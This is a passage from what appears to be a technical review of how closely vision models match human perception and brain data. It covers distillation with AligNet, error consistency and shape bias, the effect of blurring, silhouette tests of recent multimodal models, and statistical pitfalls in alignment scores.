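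The teacher model consists of SigLIP-So400m, an image-text model whose weights were left unchanged, and a small linear layer on top. The layer was trained to reproduce how likely people were to choose each pair in a triplet as the most alike. A statistical model called VICE, fitted to the human answers, supplied these probabilities. A penalty kept the layer from distorting the original representations too much. The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices on test data, where the ceiling was 66.67%.

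Next, they used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet's training photographs into 500 clusters. They made 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher answer them. Using more triplets brought no further benefit.

The teacher's answers are probabilities, which carry more information than a single choice. For a triplet of images i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the closest pair is

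p_ij = exp(s_ij / τ) / [exp(s_ij / τ) + exp(s_ik / τ) + exp(s_jk / τ)]

where τ controls how strongly the highest similarity dominates. With τ = 0.1, the similarities in the tomato, milk and table example give probabilities of 0.88 for tomato and milk, 0.08 for milk and table, and 0.04 for tomato and table.

Finally, they trained other models, the students, to produce the same probabilities. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. For each triplet, training reduces

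L = Σ p_teacher log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over the three pairs. If a student starts with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 for the same pairs, the loss is 0.52. If training moves them to 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, it drops to 0.02. A further penalty keeps the student's weights close to their original values, so that it does not lose what it already knew.

#### Gains at different levels of abstraction

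The team collected a new set of human judgements, called Levels, to see where models and people disagree. An earlier version of the paper, by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), reports that 473 people answered three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets compare broadly different things, fine triplets compare things within one category, and boundary triplets contain two images of one class and one of another. The table shows the range of scores across models.

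| Kind of triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
| Fine | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Boundary | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

A ViT-B classifier had the lowest coarse score, 36.09%, which is barely better than guessing. Supervised classifiers like it did very well on boundary triplets. They had learned to separate classes but not how the classes relate to each other, which helps explain why ImageNet accuracy predicts odd-one-out accuracy poorly.

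AligNet improved coarse judgements the most. The original DINO model, which scored best on fine triplets, did not improve on them. ViT-L's score on boundary triplets fell from 93.67% to 93.24%, although the paper lists this as a small gain.

After AligNet, every model exceeded the level of agreement between people on coarse triplets. This doesn't mean the models are more human-like than people, because, as on BAPPS, a model that always matches the majority answer scores higher than a typical person, who sometimes disagrees with the majority.

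The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. People take longer over hard triplets, but before AligNet, their response times on coarse triplets were almost unrelated to how evenly balanced a model's three similarities were. Afterwards, the rank correlation was about 0.5.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two large multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Levels. Both models did about as well as the better ordinary vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the models trained with AligNet. Since both can do far more than an image encoder such as DINOv2, this suggests that the plateau extends well beyond the networks in the 2022 study.

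AligNet brought weaker models up towards the plateau without making them larger, but it has not clearly raised the plateau. Its teacher scored 61.7%, almost the same as the 60–61.5% that the best models reached with a linear probe in 2022.

#### Effects on other tasks

Models trained with AligNet also became better at classifying images. The researchers gave four of them a single labelled example of each category in ten datasets, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify, every model improved, by as much as 9.5 percentage points. The models also performed better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images.

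Extra training of any kind might have produced some of this effect. To check, the team trained a comparison model without the human-like adjustment and showed people triplets on which the two models gave different answers. Every participant chose the AligNet model's answer more often than the comparison model's.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (May 2026) compared nine AligNet models with their original versions. It reduced each model's similarities to 50 dimensions so that no model gained an advantage from a longer representation. The AligNet versions had higher average odd-one-out accuracy (0.579 versus 0.480) and a higher average correlation with recordings from macaque IT cortex (0.404 versus 0.352, not divided by a noise ceiling). The IT recordings used photographs of the same 1,854 kinds of object as the human judgements behind AligNet, so the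 gain might be smaller for other kinds of object. Training on human-like similarities still improved the match with the brain recordings without using brain data or making the models larger.

Methods meant to make models more human-like do not always help on new tasks. Demircan and colleagues tested one such method, gLocal, which AligNet builds on, in their learning experiments. It improved predictions of people's choices for two of seven models.

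### When context changes the answer

All these methods give each image a fixed representation, so the similarity between two images never changes, but people's judgments of similarity can change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities paired the two vehicles. People who also saw a picture of a deer as context paired the dog with the cart, because both pictures contained animals.

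To reproduce this, Born and colleagues made similarity depend on a context image c:

s_ij|c = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

Here A_c is a matrix that a small network calculates from the context image's representation. It strengthens some features and weakens others, so a context image of a deer can give more weight to animal features and less to vehicle features. Adding context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a similar model without it. Accuracy improved for DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, in both their original and AligNet versions.

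The test's design favours context, however. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each response into six triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with each of the six rejected ones. The "odd one out" is therefore a picture that someone considered less like the central one than the other two, and a model that cannot see the central picture lacks information that the person used.

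Context is also not the main reason that vision models fall short of the human ceiling on THINGS. Like those models, VICE gives every object a fixed representation, yet it matches about 64% of human choices, which is within about three points of the ceiling. The models probed in the 2022 study matched at most 61.5%. VICE has the advantage of learning from human answers about the same images used in the test, but its score shows that a vision model could improve on 61.5% without any sensitivity to context.

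## Making the mistakes people make

Naming the object in a photograph has a correct answer, whereas people can disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out without anyone being wrong. Two observers who each name 80% of the objects correctly may fail on the same difficult photographs or on completely different ones. Error consistency distinguishes these cases.

A decline in error consistency is harder to interpret than a decline on the other measures. Once a model becomes more accurate than people, it has fewer errors to share with them, so the score can fall because of how it is calculated. Among recent models, error consistency varies widely even at the same accuracy, and it does not generally fall in the most accurate ones.

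### How error consistency works

Suppose a person and a model label the same set of images. They agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Let a₁ be the person's accuracy and a₂ the model's. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on this share of the images:

p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

When both are 95% accurate, this chance agreement is already 90.5%, so raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. Error consistency corrects for it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

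κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the observed agreement. A κ of 1 means the person and the model fail on exactly the same images. A κ of 0 means they share no more errors than chance would produce, and a negative value means they share fewer. The formula ignores which wrong answer each gives. If a person calls a bear a dog and the model calls it a truck, that still counts as agreement.

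Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the main benchmark for this measure, model-vs-human, in 2021. They found that networks trained on much larger image collections often made more human-like errors, although a clear gap remained. As Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, the benchmark uses ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. In 17 experiments, people and models classify versions of these photographs with added noise, inverted colours and other changes, as well as sketches and silhouettes. People see each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupts further processing. The average error consistency between people is 0.43.

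### Shape bias

The same benchmark includes 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People score 0.96, so they nearly always answer "cat". Early ImageNet networks mostly classified images by texture. In 2023, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters reached 0.87, which suggested that scale could close most of the gap with people.

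But the formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, so a model can have a high shape bias while failing on most of the images. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports that, for objects without shading, five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. That gives a shape bias of 0.56, even though the networks identified neither in 38% of trials. People identified the shape in 87% of trials, but the two tests were not identical, because the researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture.

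### A decline that comes from arithmetic

Suppose people label 70% of a set of images correctly. The table shows the highest error consistency a model could reach at different accuracies.

| Model accuracy | Chance agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
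| 90% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

When the model is 90% accurate and people are 70% accurate, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. People get 30% of the images wrong and the model gets 10% wrong, so the model is right and people are wrong on at least 20% of the images, and agreement cannot exceed 0.80. The highest possible κ is therefore (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.41.

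The last column is an inverted U that peaks at human accuracy. This shape would appear even if exactly the same images were hardest for the model and for people, and the model failed on fewer of them. A fall in error consistency beyond human accuracy therefore does not by itself show that better models recognise objects in a less human way.

However, this limit does not explain every low score. A model with 90% accuracy could reach a κ of 0.41, so its accuracy would not explain a κ of 0.10.

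### Blurring the model's view

Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text, had the highest published error consistency on model-vs-human until 2026. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos used it as a classifier in 2023 and suggested that its human-like errors might come from learning to generate images, or from the noise added to images during training.

Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. To test whether losing this detail was enough, they blurred the test images for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an image-text model that does not generate pictures, without retraining it. The blur replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and σ controlled how far the averaging spread.

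| Classifier | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Vision transformer, 22 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred (σ = 2.5 pixels) | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring the pictures raised OpenCLIP's error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, well above Imagen's, and brought its shape bias to the human level. Shrinking the pictures to Imagen's size and enlarging them again had almost as much effect. Imagen's error consistency is therefore weak evidence that generative training makes vision more human-like.

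Most of the other models tested also improved. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 on blurred images, compared with 0.78 for a ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had retrained with noise like that used in Imagen's training.

The table also shows that a larger model can look more or less human-like depending on the measure. The 22-billion-parameter transformer has a much higher shape bias than the far smaller unblurred OpenCLIP model, but slightly lower error consistency.

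#### Why blurring helps

The human eye loses fine detail, and the early stages of visual processing lose more, especially when a picture appears briefly. Wolff and colleagues used measurements of how well people detect stripes of different widths and speeds of flicker to estimate what people can see in 200 milliseconds. The best blur for OpenCLIP closely matched this estimate. Filtering the images with the human sensitivity curve gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the best blur.

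They also used the human responses to search for the filter that maximises error consistency. This filter again removed mainly fine detail and scored 0.38. That score may be slightly too high, because the search used all the benchmark's images, leaving none for testing.

Too much blur lowered error consistency again, so the curve for blur strength is also an inverted U. Light blur removes detail that people could not use in such a short time, but heavy blur also removes detail that they could use.

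Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average, and this could explain part of the benefit, because κ can go higher when a model is as accurate as people. With people at 72%, the highest possible κ is about 0.84 for a model at 78% and 1 for a model at 72%. That is an increase of 19%, while OpenCLIP's κ rose by 32%. This comparison is rough because the benchmark computes κ separately for each distortion and strength. But matching human accuracy was not enough to produce a high κ, since Imagen's accuracy is also close to the human average and its κ is only 0.31.

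Some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision on this benchmark therefore comes from unequal viewing conditions. The model receives the whole picture in full detail, while people see it for a fifth of a second. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times. With more time, people would make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of them would come from lapses of attention or pressing the wrong key, which would make error consistency harder to measure.

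#### The limit for the whole benchmark

Wolff and colleagues also calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and error consistency from the real human responses. For a model and person j, they rewrote κ as

κ_j = 2(r_j − pq_j) / (p + q_j − 2pq_j)

where p is the model's accuracy, q_j is the person's accuracy, and r_j is the share of images that both label correctly. Once p is fixed, only r_j can change. An ideal model that gets exactly k images right should therefore choose roughly the k images that most people got right, with some adjustment for differences in people's accuracy. Wolff and colleagues found this ideal for every k, distortion and strength, then combined the results into a Pareto frontier.

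The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. This is above the average of 0.43 between people because, as on BAPPS, the ideal model matches the majority. As accuracy rises further, the highest possible consistency falls, reaching zero at perfect accuracy. Even the best filtered model is well below the peak, so accuracy is not yet the main obstacle to more human-like errors.

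Wolff and colleagues think the trade-off is more than a property of the formula, because a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not. They may often be right about the features, but the frontier does not prove it. People who could look at the pictures for longer would also make fewer mistakes, and their error consistency with people who saw the pictures briefly could fall for the same arithmetical reason.

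### Recent models on silhouettes

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) compared 45 models with people on 80 black silhouettes, which show only outlines. The models had to assign each silhouette to one of 16 categories. They were 15 image encoders, seven open vision-language models and 23 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ten people had labelled the same silhouettes in an earlier experiment.

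The people averaged 71.9% accuracy, and 34 of the models did better. The average error consistency between two people was 0.489, which Athreya and Malladi used as the human ceiling. Four of the 34 more accurate models reached this ceiling. The table lists these four, along with two encoders for comparison. The last column shows how often each model gave the most common human answer, whether or not it was correct.

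| Model | Accuracy | Error consistency | Match with most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 86.5% |
| CLIP-B/32 | 75.0% | 0.453 | 73.8% |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 83.8% | 0.365 | 75.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 62 of the 80 silhouettes correctly but gave the most common human answer on 65, so it repeated some of people's most common mistakes. SigLIP labelled 67 correctly but matched the most common human answer on only 60, so it was often right where that answer was wrong.

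Opus 4.6's error consistency of 0.589 is similar to that of a person whose mistakes are unusually typical. One of the ten people scored slightly higher, at 0.616 with the rest of the group, so the model's score does not mean that it is more human-like than people.

#### Evidence against an inevitable fall

Four models appear to be both more accurate than people and as consistent with them as people are with one another, which suggests that exceeding human accuracy does not always make a model's errors much less human-like. GPT-5.4 Pro is also more accurate than SigLIP and has much higher error consistency, so SigLIP's low error consistency was not an unavoidable result of its accuracy.

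The title *More Accurate, Less Human* suggests a decline, but the overall relationship in the data is weakly positive. Across the 45 models, those with higher accuracy tended to have higher error consistency (rank correlation 0.38). Averaging the published scores within three ranges of accuracy gives a rise followed by a plateau:

| Accuracy | Number of models | Average error consistency |
|---|---|---|
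| Below the human average | 11 | 0.28 |
| From the human average to 82% | 24 | 0.41 |
| Above 82% | 10 | 0.40 |

Larger models did not do worse either. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of these models, but each sells smaller and larger versions. Error consistency rose from 0.292 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.395 for GPT-5 Mini and 0.470 for GPT-5. For Gemini 2.5, it rose from 0.324 for Flash-Lite to 0.344 for Flash and 0.372 for Pro. The three versions of Claude 4.5 all scored between 0.427 and 0.441. These results fit better with the rising behavioural curve that Gokce and Schrimpf found than with an inverted U.

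Scores rose and fell across newer versions. Claude Opus rose from 0.431 in version 4.5 to 0.589 in version 4.6, then dropped to 0.329 in version 4.7 and partly recovered to 0.389 in version 4.8. OpenAI's models went from 0.470 for GPT-5 to 0.510 for GPT-5.5, with a dip in between. Opus 4.7 labelled only three more silhouettes correctly than Opus 4.6, a gain too small to explain most of the drop between them, even though that drop looks like a divergence phase.

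#### How far to trust the result

Eighty images are too few to rank individual models with confidence. Resampling the images gives a 95% interval of 69% to 85% for Opus 4.6's accuracy, which includes the human average. Among the four leading models, only GPT-5.4 Pro has an interval entirely above that average (77% to 92%), but its score leaves out six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer. Picking the highest of 45 uncertain scores also favours models that happened to do well on these images.

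The human average of 71.9% may also be easy to beat. The silhouettes belong to the collection used in model-vs-human, in which people see each image for only 200 milliseconds.

A high score on silhouettes also does not carry over to other tasks. Athreya and Malladi gave the models 500 odd-one-out questions about objects from THINGS and compared their answers with the most common human choice. Opus 4.6 matched 40.4%, barely more than the 39% it would get by always choosing the same position. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 56.2%. On a similar task with coloured marks from charts, Opus 4.6 matched only 54.2% of human choices, compared with 70% for the encoder DINOv2.

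Closed models replied in words, while the researchers classified silhouettes for the encoders by comparing each encoder's representation of a silhouette with its average representation for each category. Comparisons between an encoder and a chatbot therefore mix differences in vision with differences in how the researchers obtained the answers.

### Mild and severe distortions

An average over a whole benchmark can hide large differences between easy and difficult images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, from March 2026, reanalysed the model-vs-human data according to how much each distortion harmed human performance. Its difficulty score is

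Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

Here l_d and l_u are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, after a transformation that spreads out values near 0% and 100%. s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted images. Δ puts distortions as different as noise and reduced contrast on the same scale, and it becomes more negative the more a distortion harms recognition.

The 65 combinations of distortion and strength, together with the undistorted images, fell into four groups. In one, people did about as well as on undistorted images. In another, they were guessing, and error consistency between people was very low. The researchers left that group out of the ranking of models, because images that people can't recognise are of little use for studying how they recognise objects. The main comparison used the two groups in between, which had mild and severe distortions.

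For each model, the researchers averaged error consistency with a second measure, misclassification agreement, which checks whether a model and a person choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. They divided the result by the agreement between people. Vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP matched people well at both levels of difficulty. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers under mild distortion but less so under severe distortion, where their error consistency fell almost to zero for blurred images and images with uniform noise.

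The result for mild distortions looks like part of a divergence phase. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear images, but their errors were less human-like. Under severe distortion the order reversed, so the transformers had not lost human alignment in general. A benchmark with more severe distortions could rank the same transformers as more human-like than the convolutional networks.

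No model in this study came close to the level of agreement between people. Athreya and Malladi found four models that did, possibly because they included newer vision-language models and measured error consistency only on silhouettes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* also compares families of models rather than models of increasing size, so it cannot show where a turning point occurs.

### Recognising an object's overall shape

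A larger study of shape, published in *iScience* in September 2026 by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University, gives a less favourable picture of current models. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were plain silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. Others filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but removed its overall outline.

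None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. When recognition depended only on the silhouette, the networks consistently did worse than people. Networks trained on images and text had more human-like accuracy overall, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it in isolation.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports He's conclusion that image-recognition models are less human-like than people often assume, even though they learn from huge numbers of photographs taken by people.

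This seems to contradict Athreya and Malladi, who found that most models beat people on silhouettes. The two studies used different images and networks, and the *iScience* study had 48 categories while the other had 16. How long people saw each picture may also matter, since a longer look would raise human accuracy. Whether models have passed human accuracy on silhouettes therefore depends on the test, and so does any claim about how their errors change after that.

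Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that more data will not solve the problem because convolutional networks favour texture by design, and that only architectures able to combine information across the whole image will fix this. The blurring experiment only partly supports this view. A convolutional ResNet-101 can reach a shape bias of 0.80 without any change in its design or training, but only because blurring removes much of the texture. The higher proportion of shape answers does not show that the network has combined the parts of an outline into a whole, which is what the silhouettes filled with crosses test. The 22-billion-parameter transformer's shape bias of 0.87 does not contradict Kayyam's argument, which concerns convolutional networks.

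### Adversarial robustness and human categories

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist alterations that people barely notice, so it might also make the network's categories more human-like. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026).

They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, and looked for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. An image generator called BigGAN produced candidates, and a search program kept adjusting the generator's input. If the aim was for one network to see category A and the other category B, the program minimised

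L = −log f₁(A) − log f₂(B)

where f₁(A) is the probability that one network gives to A, and f₂(B) is the probability that the other gives to B. The loss is lowest when both networks are certain of different answers. One image might look like a lion to one network and a race car to the other.

The search produced 1,008 images, and 60 people took part in the experiment. Ten people judged each image by choosing between the two categories. This test has no correct answer, so the arithmetic that limits error consistency does not apply. Reznik and colleagues counted how often a model chose the same category as a person.

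The four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make the networks disagree with each other. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only about half the time.

The average of about 50% across all four networks follows from the design, because the two networks always predict different categories and each human answer matches exactly one of them. However, no network did better than the others, and a truly human-like one would have stood out. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, those predictions matched the choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

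Another 17 robust networks provide a fairer estimate because the researchers did not use them to make the images. They agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, against a human ceiling of about 86% to 88%. On average, a network and an individual person agreed on 67.3% of the images, two people agreed on 81.3%, and two networks agreed on only 67.2%. These robust networks therefore do not share a single non-human way of categorizing the images.

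Among the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with parameter count, accuracy on ordinary images or adversarial robustness, although the larger networks tended to be more accurate and more robust. With only 17 networks, the study could easily miss a moderate rise or fall in agreement.

All the networks in the study were robust, so the study does not show whether adversarial training helps compared with ordinary training. It may help on some measures and not others. In Linsley and colleagues' comparison with ClickMe, the network whose important image regions best matched those chosen by people was adversarially trained. A network can become more like people in the parts of an image it uses and still classify many images differently than they do.

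## What a similarity score can and cannot show

A graph of human alignment against capability can bend for reasons unrelated to how models see. High accuracy limits error consistency, for example, but this affects only that measure. Problems with choosing models, fitting them to human data and setting a ceiling affect nearly every comparison in this field. They can create a false turning point, or hide or move a real one.

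### Trend lines through the best models

Linsley and colleagues draw trend lines through the models with the highest similarity scores at each level of accuracy. Such a line depends partly on how many models researchers tested at each level, because a larger group is more likely to include one with an unusually high score.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose alignment has no relation to accuracy, and scores at every accuracy follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The expected best score among n models is

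0.45 + 0.03 × e_n

where e_n is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean and the best of n random draws. It is 1.54 for 10 models and 2.51 for 100.

| ImageNet accuracy | Number of models | Average score | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0.45 | 0.496 |
| 70% | 100 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.45 | 0.496 |

The best scores form an inverted U that peaks at 70% accuracy, although the average model is equally human-like at every accuracy. Testing different numbers of models at each accuracy can also hide a real decline. If the average score dropped to 0.43 at 80% accuracy, but researchers tested 100 models there and only 10 at 70%, the expected best score would still rise from 0.496 at 70% to 0.505 at 80%.

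Uneven groups are common. Athreya and Malladi's silhouette study had 24 models in the middle range of accuracy and only 10 or 11 on each side. Researchers can correct for the imbalance by drawing the same number of models at random from each range, or by comparing a fixed percentile instead of the maximum. In the example, the 90th percentile is about 0.49 at every accuracy.

Selection cannot explain the rise and fall of Perceptual Scores within single networks, or the negative correlation that Qian and colleagues found across all 43 of their models.

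### Models that differ in several ways at once

Averages avoid the problem with maximums but can still be confounded, because size, training data, objective and release date tend to change together in ready-made models. Suppose every model trained on labels scores 0.50 and every model trained without labels scores 0.45, whatever its size. If engineers train their largest models without labels, the average score will drop at large sizes even though size has no effect.

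The 47 models in *Only Brains Align with Brains* show how much these other differences can matter. Twenty-six are versions of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks using the same 4 million indoor scenes, and they matched human brain recordings worse than all the other models. A CLIP model also built on ResNet-50, but trained on 400 million captioned images, was among the best. Networks of similar size therefore rank near both the top and the bottom, and the average score at that size would depend heavily on whether the 26 were included.

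Qian and colleagues reduced this problem by using only models trained on the standard ImageNet images, so differences in training data cannot explain the decline they found. The models still differ in architecture and training procedure.

### When fitting hides the differences between models

Flexible fitting to human data can make very different networks give similar predictions. For example, linear probing narrowed the gaps between networks with different training objectives.

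Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. They started with 20 vision models and the odd-one-out judgements from THINGS, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fitted a linear transformation to each model using 4.5 million human judgements.
2. They adjusted the randomness of each fitted model's answers so that its simulated answers were as variable as people's.
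3. They picked one fitted model and had it generate artificial answers, which took the place of human data.
4. They fitted all 20 original models to these answers from scratch and tested them on new images.

The model that generated the answers should score highest. It did so less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the scores do carry some information about which model generated the answers. But the top-scoring model is often the wrong one, even with more data than most experiments could collect.

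Adding ten more models lowered the success rate to about 70%. The success rate was 73.7% for identifying only the type of training (supervised, unsupervised or image-text) and 70.3% for telling convolutional networks from transformers. The latter is a poor result for a choice between two options.

Differences in the models' number of dimensions did not explain the errors, since recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 dimensions. The errors were more common when fitting had greatly changed which images a model represented as similar, and when the fitted representation spread its information over many dimensions.

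The errors also favoured particular models. A CLIP model based on ResNet-50 often scored best on answers that another model had generated. EfficientNet-B7, NASNet Large and Inception-ResNet-V2 were among the models that often failed to score best on their own answers. All three are accurate ImageNet classifiers, so this bias could make a curve turn down too early. However, their similarities were also further from people's before any fitting, so the bias does not show that they are more human-like than their scores suggest.

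Less flexible fitting made the models easier to tell apart but lowered their average accuracy in predicting human choices. A researcher who always picks the fitting method that predicts best will therefore tend to pick one that distinguishes models poorly. Avitan and Golan caution that their results cover only behaviour and that the problem could be milder or more severe for brain recordings.

There are signs of it in brain data too. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine network designs with human brain scans for 62 object images. After training and fitting, all nine predicted the brain responses well. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) offers a possible reason, which is that networks with different designs, tasks and training data share a small set of dimensions. Reducing a network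 to fewer than ten of these barely changed its similarity to the human brain.

If a few shared dimensions produce most of the score, a more capable model could change nearly everything else about how it represents images without its score falling much. A plateau in brain prediction is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped diverging from the brain.

### Predicting the model from the brain

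Neural predictivity does not penalise a model for features the brain lacks. If 200 of a model's 1,000 features corresponded to everything a set of neurons does and the other 800 had no counterpart in the brain, the model would still predict those neurons perfectly. A larger version with 8,000 unmatched features instead of 800 could get the same score.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto addressed this by also running the test in reverse. In *Reverse predictivity for bidirectional comparison of neural networks and biological brains* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), they measure how well neurons predict a model's features. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against indoor and outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the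 same objects as outlines, drawings and in other artistic styles.

The models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' features less well. The features that matched the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour.

Electrodes record only a small number of neurons, while a model has thousands of features, so the neurons might predict the model poorly just because most of the brain is missing from the data. The best answer to this objection comes from Muzellec and Kar, who did not find the same imbalance when they compared neurons from one animal's brain with neurons from another's, although those recordings were limited too.

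#### Two directions, opposite results

A follow-up study, *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks*, shows that a change can make a network look more brain-like in one direction of comparison but not in the other. It compared versions of a ResNet-50 trained using SimCLR with 168 recording sites in macaque IT. Some versions had a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance of the representation falls from its largest dimension to its smaller ones. A faster fall concentrates the information in fewer dimensions.

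In the versions with the fastest fall, the share of variance in the model's features that neurons could explain rose from 12% to 29%. Prediction in the usual direction got worse. The study combines the two directions with the formula

B = 2FR / (F + R)

where F is the variance in the neurons that the model explains and R is the variance in the model that the neurons explain. B rose from about 20% to 31%. Solving for F gives about 60% before the change and 33% after it, which is a much bigger loss than the "modest" one the study describes. The published numbers are rounded averages, so 60% in particular is a rough estimate.

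The new versions would therefore score as less brain-like on the usual test and more brain-like on the reverse test. The study covers one network design and one layer, so it is weak evidence of which result is typical. But it shows that a turning point found in one direction need not appear in the other. The published curves of neural predictivity against accuracy use only the usual direction.

### Using another brain as the standard

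In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should count as brain-like only if it resembles a brain as closely as another brain does.

This standard depends on the brain area. In Qian and colleagues' data, the two monkeys' category information correlated at 0.63 in V4 but 0.41 in IT. A model that scored 0.35 in both areas would reach 56% of the standard in V4 and 85% in IT.

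*Only Brains Align with Brains* applied the standard to scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With a fitted linear mapping, the best models matched or exceeded the brain-to-brain scores in almost every visual area. With RSA, which involves no fitting, they showed no such saturation.

The models that exceeded the brain-to-brain score are not more like a human brain than another human brain is. Scans of a single person are very noisy, which makes one brain a poor predictor of another, while a model's activations have no such noise. The study also calculated a stricter standard by averaging the scans of nine people to predict the tenth, which removes much of the noise and gives a substantially higher score.

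Researchers who use the lower standard could conclude that models have reached the ceiling when they can still improve. Once scores are close to the maximum, it is also hard to distinguish good models from better ones, so improvement can appear to plateau.

#### Patterns across brain areas

The study compared each visual area with all the others to distinguish between models with similar scores. For example, one person's V1 closely resembles another person's V1 but resembles some other areas much less. This pattern of scores was very consistent from person to person, so a model of V1 should reproduce it.

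None of the models matched the patterns as well as people matched one another. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest overall scores, did badly on this test in most areas. Their features could predict V1 and higher areas about equally well, which is useful for prediction but makes them unlike V1.

Here is a simplified example with invented scores for three areas:

| Source of the prediction | V1 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
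|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

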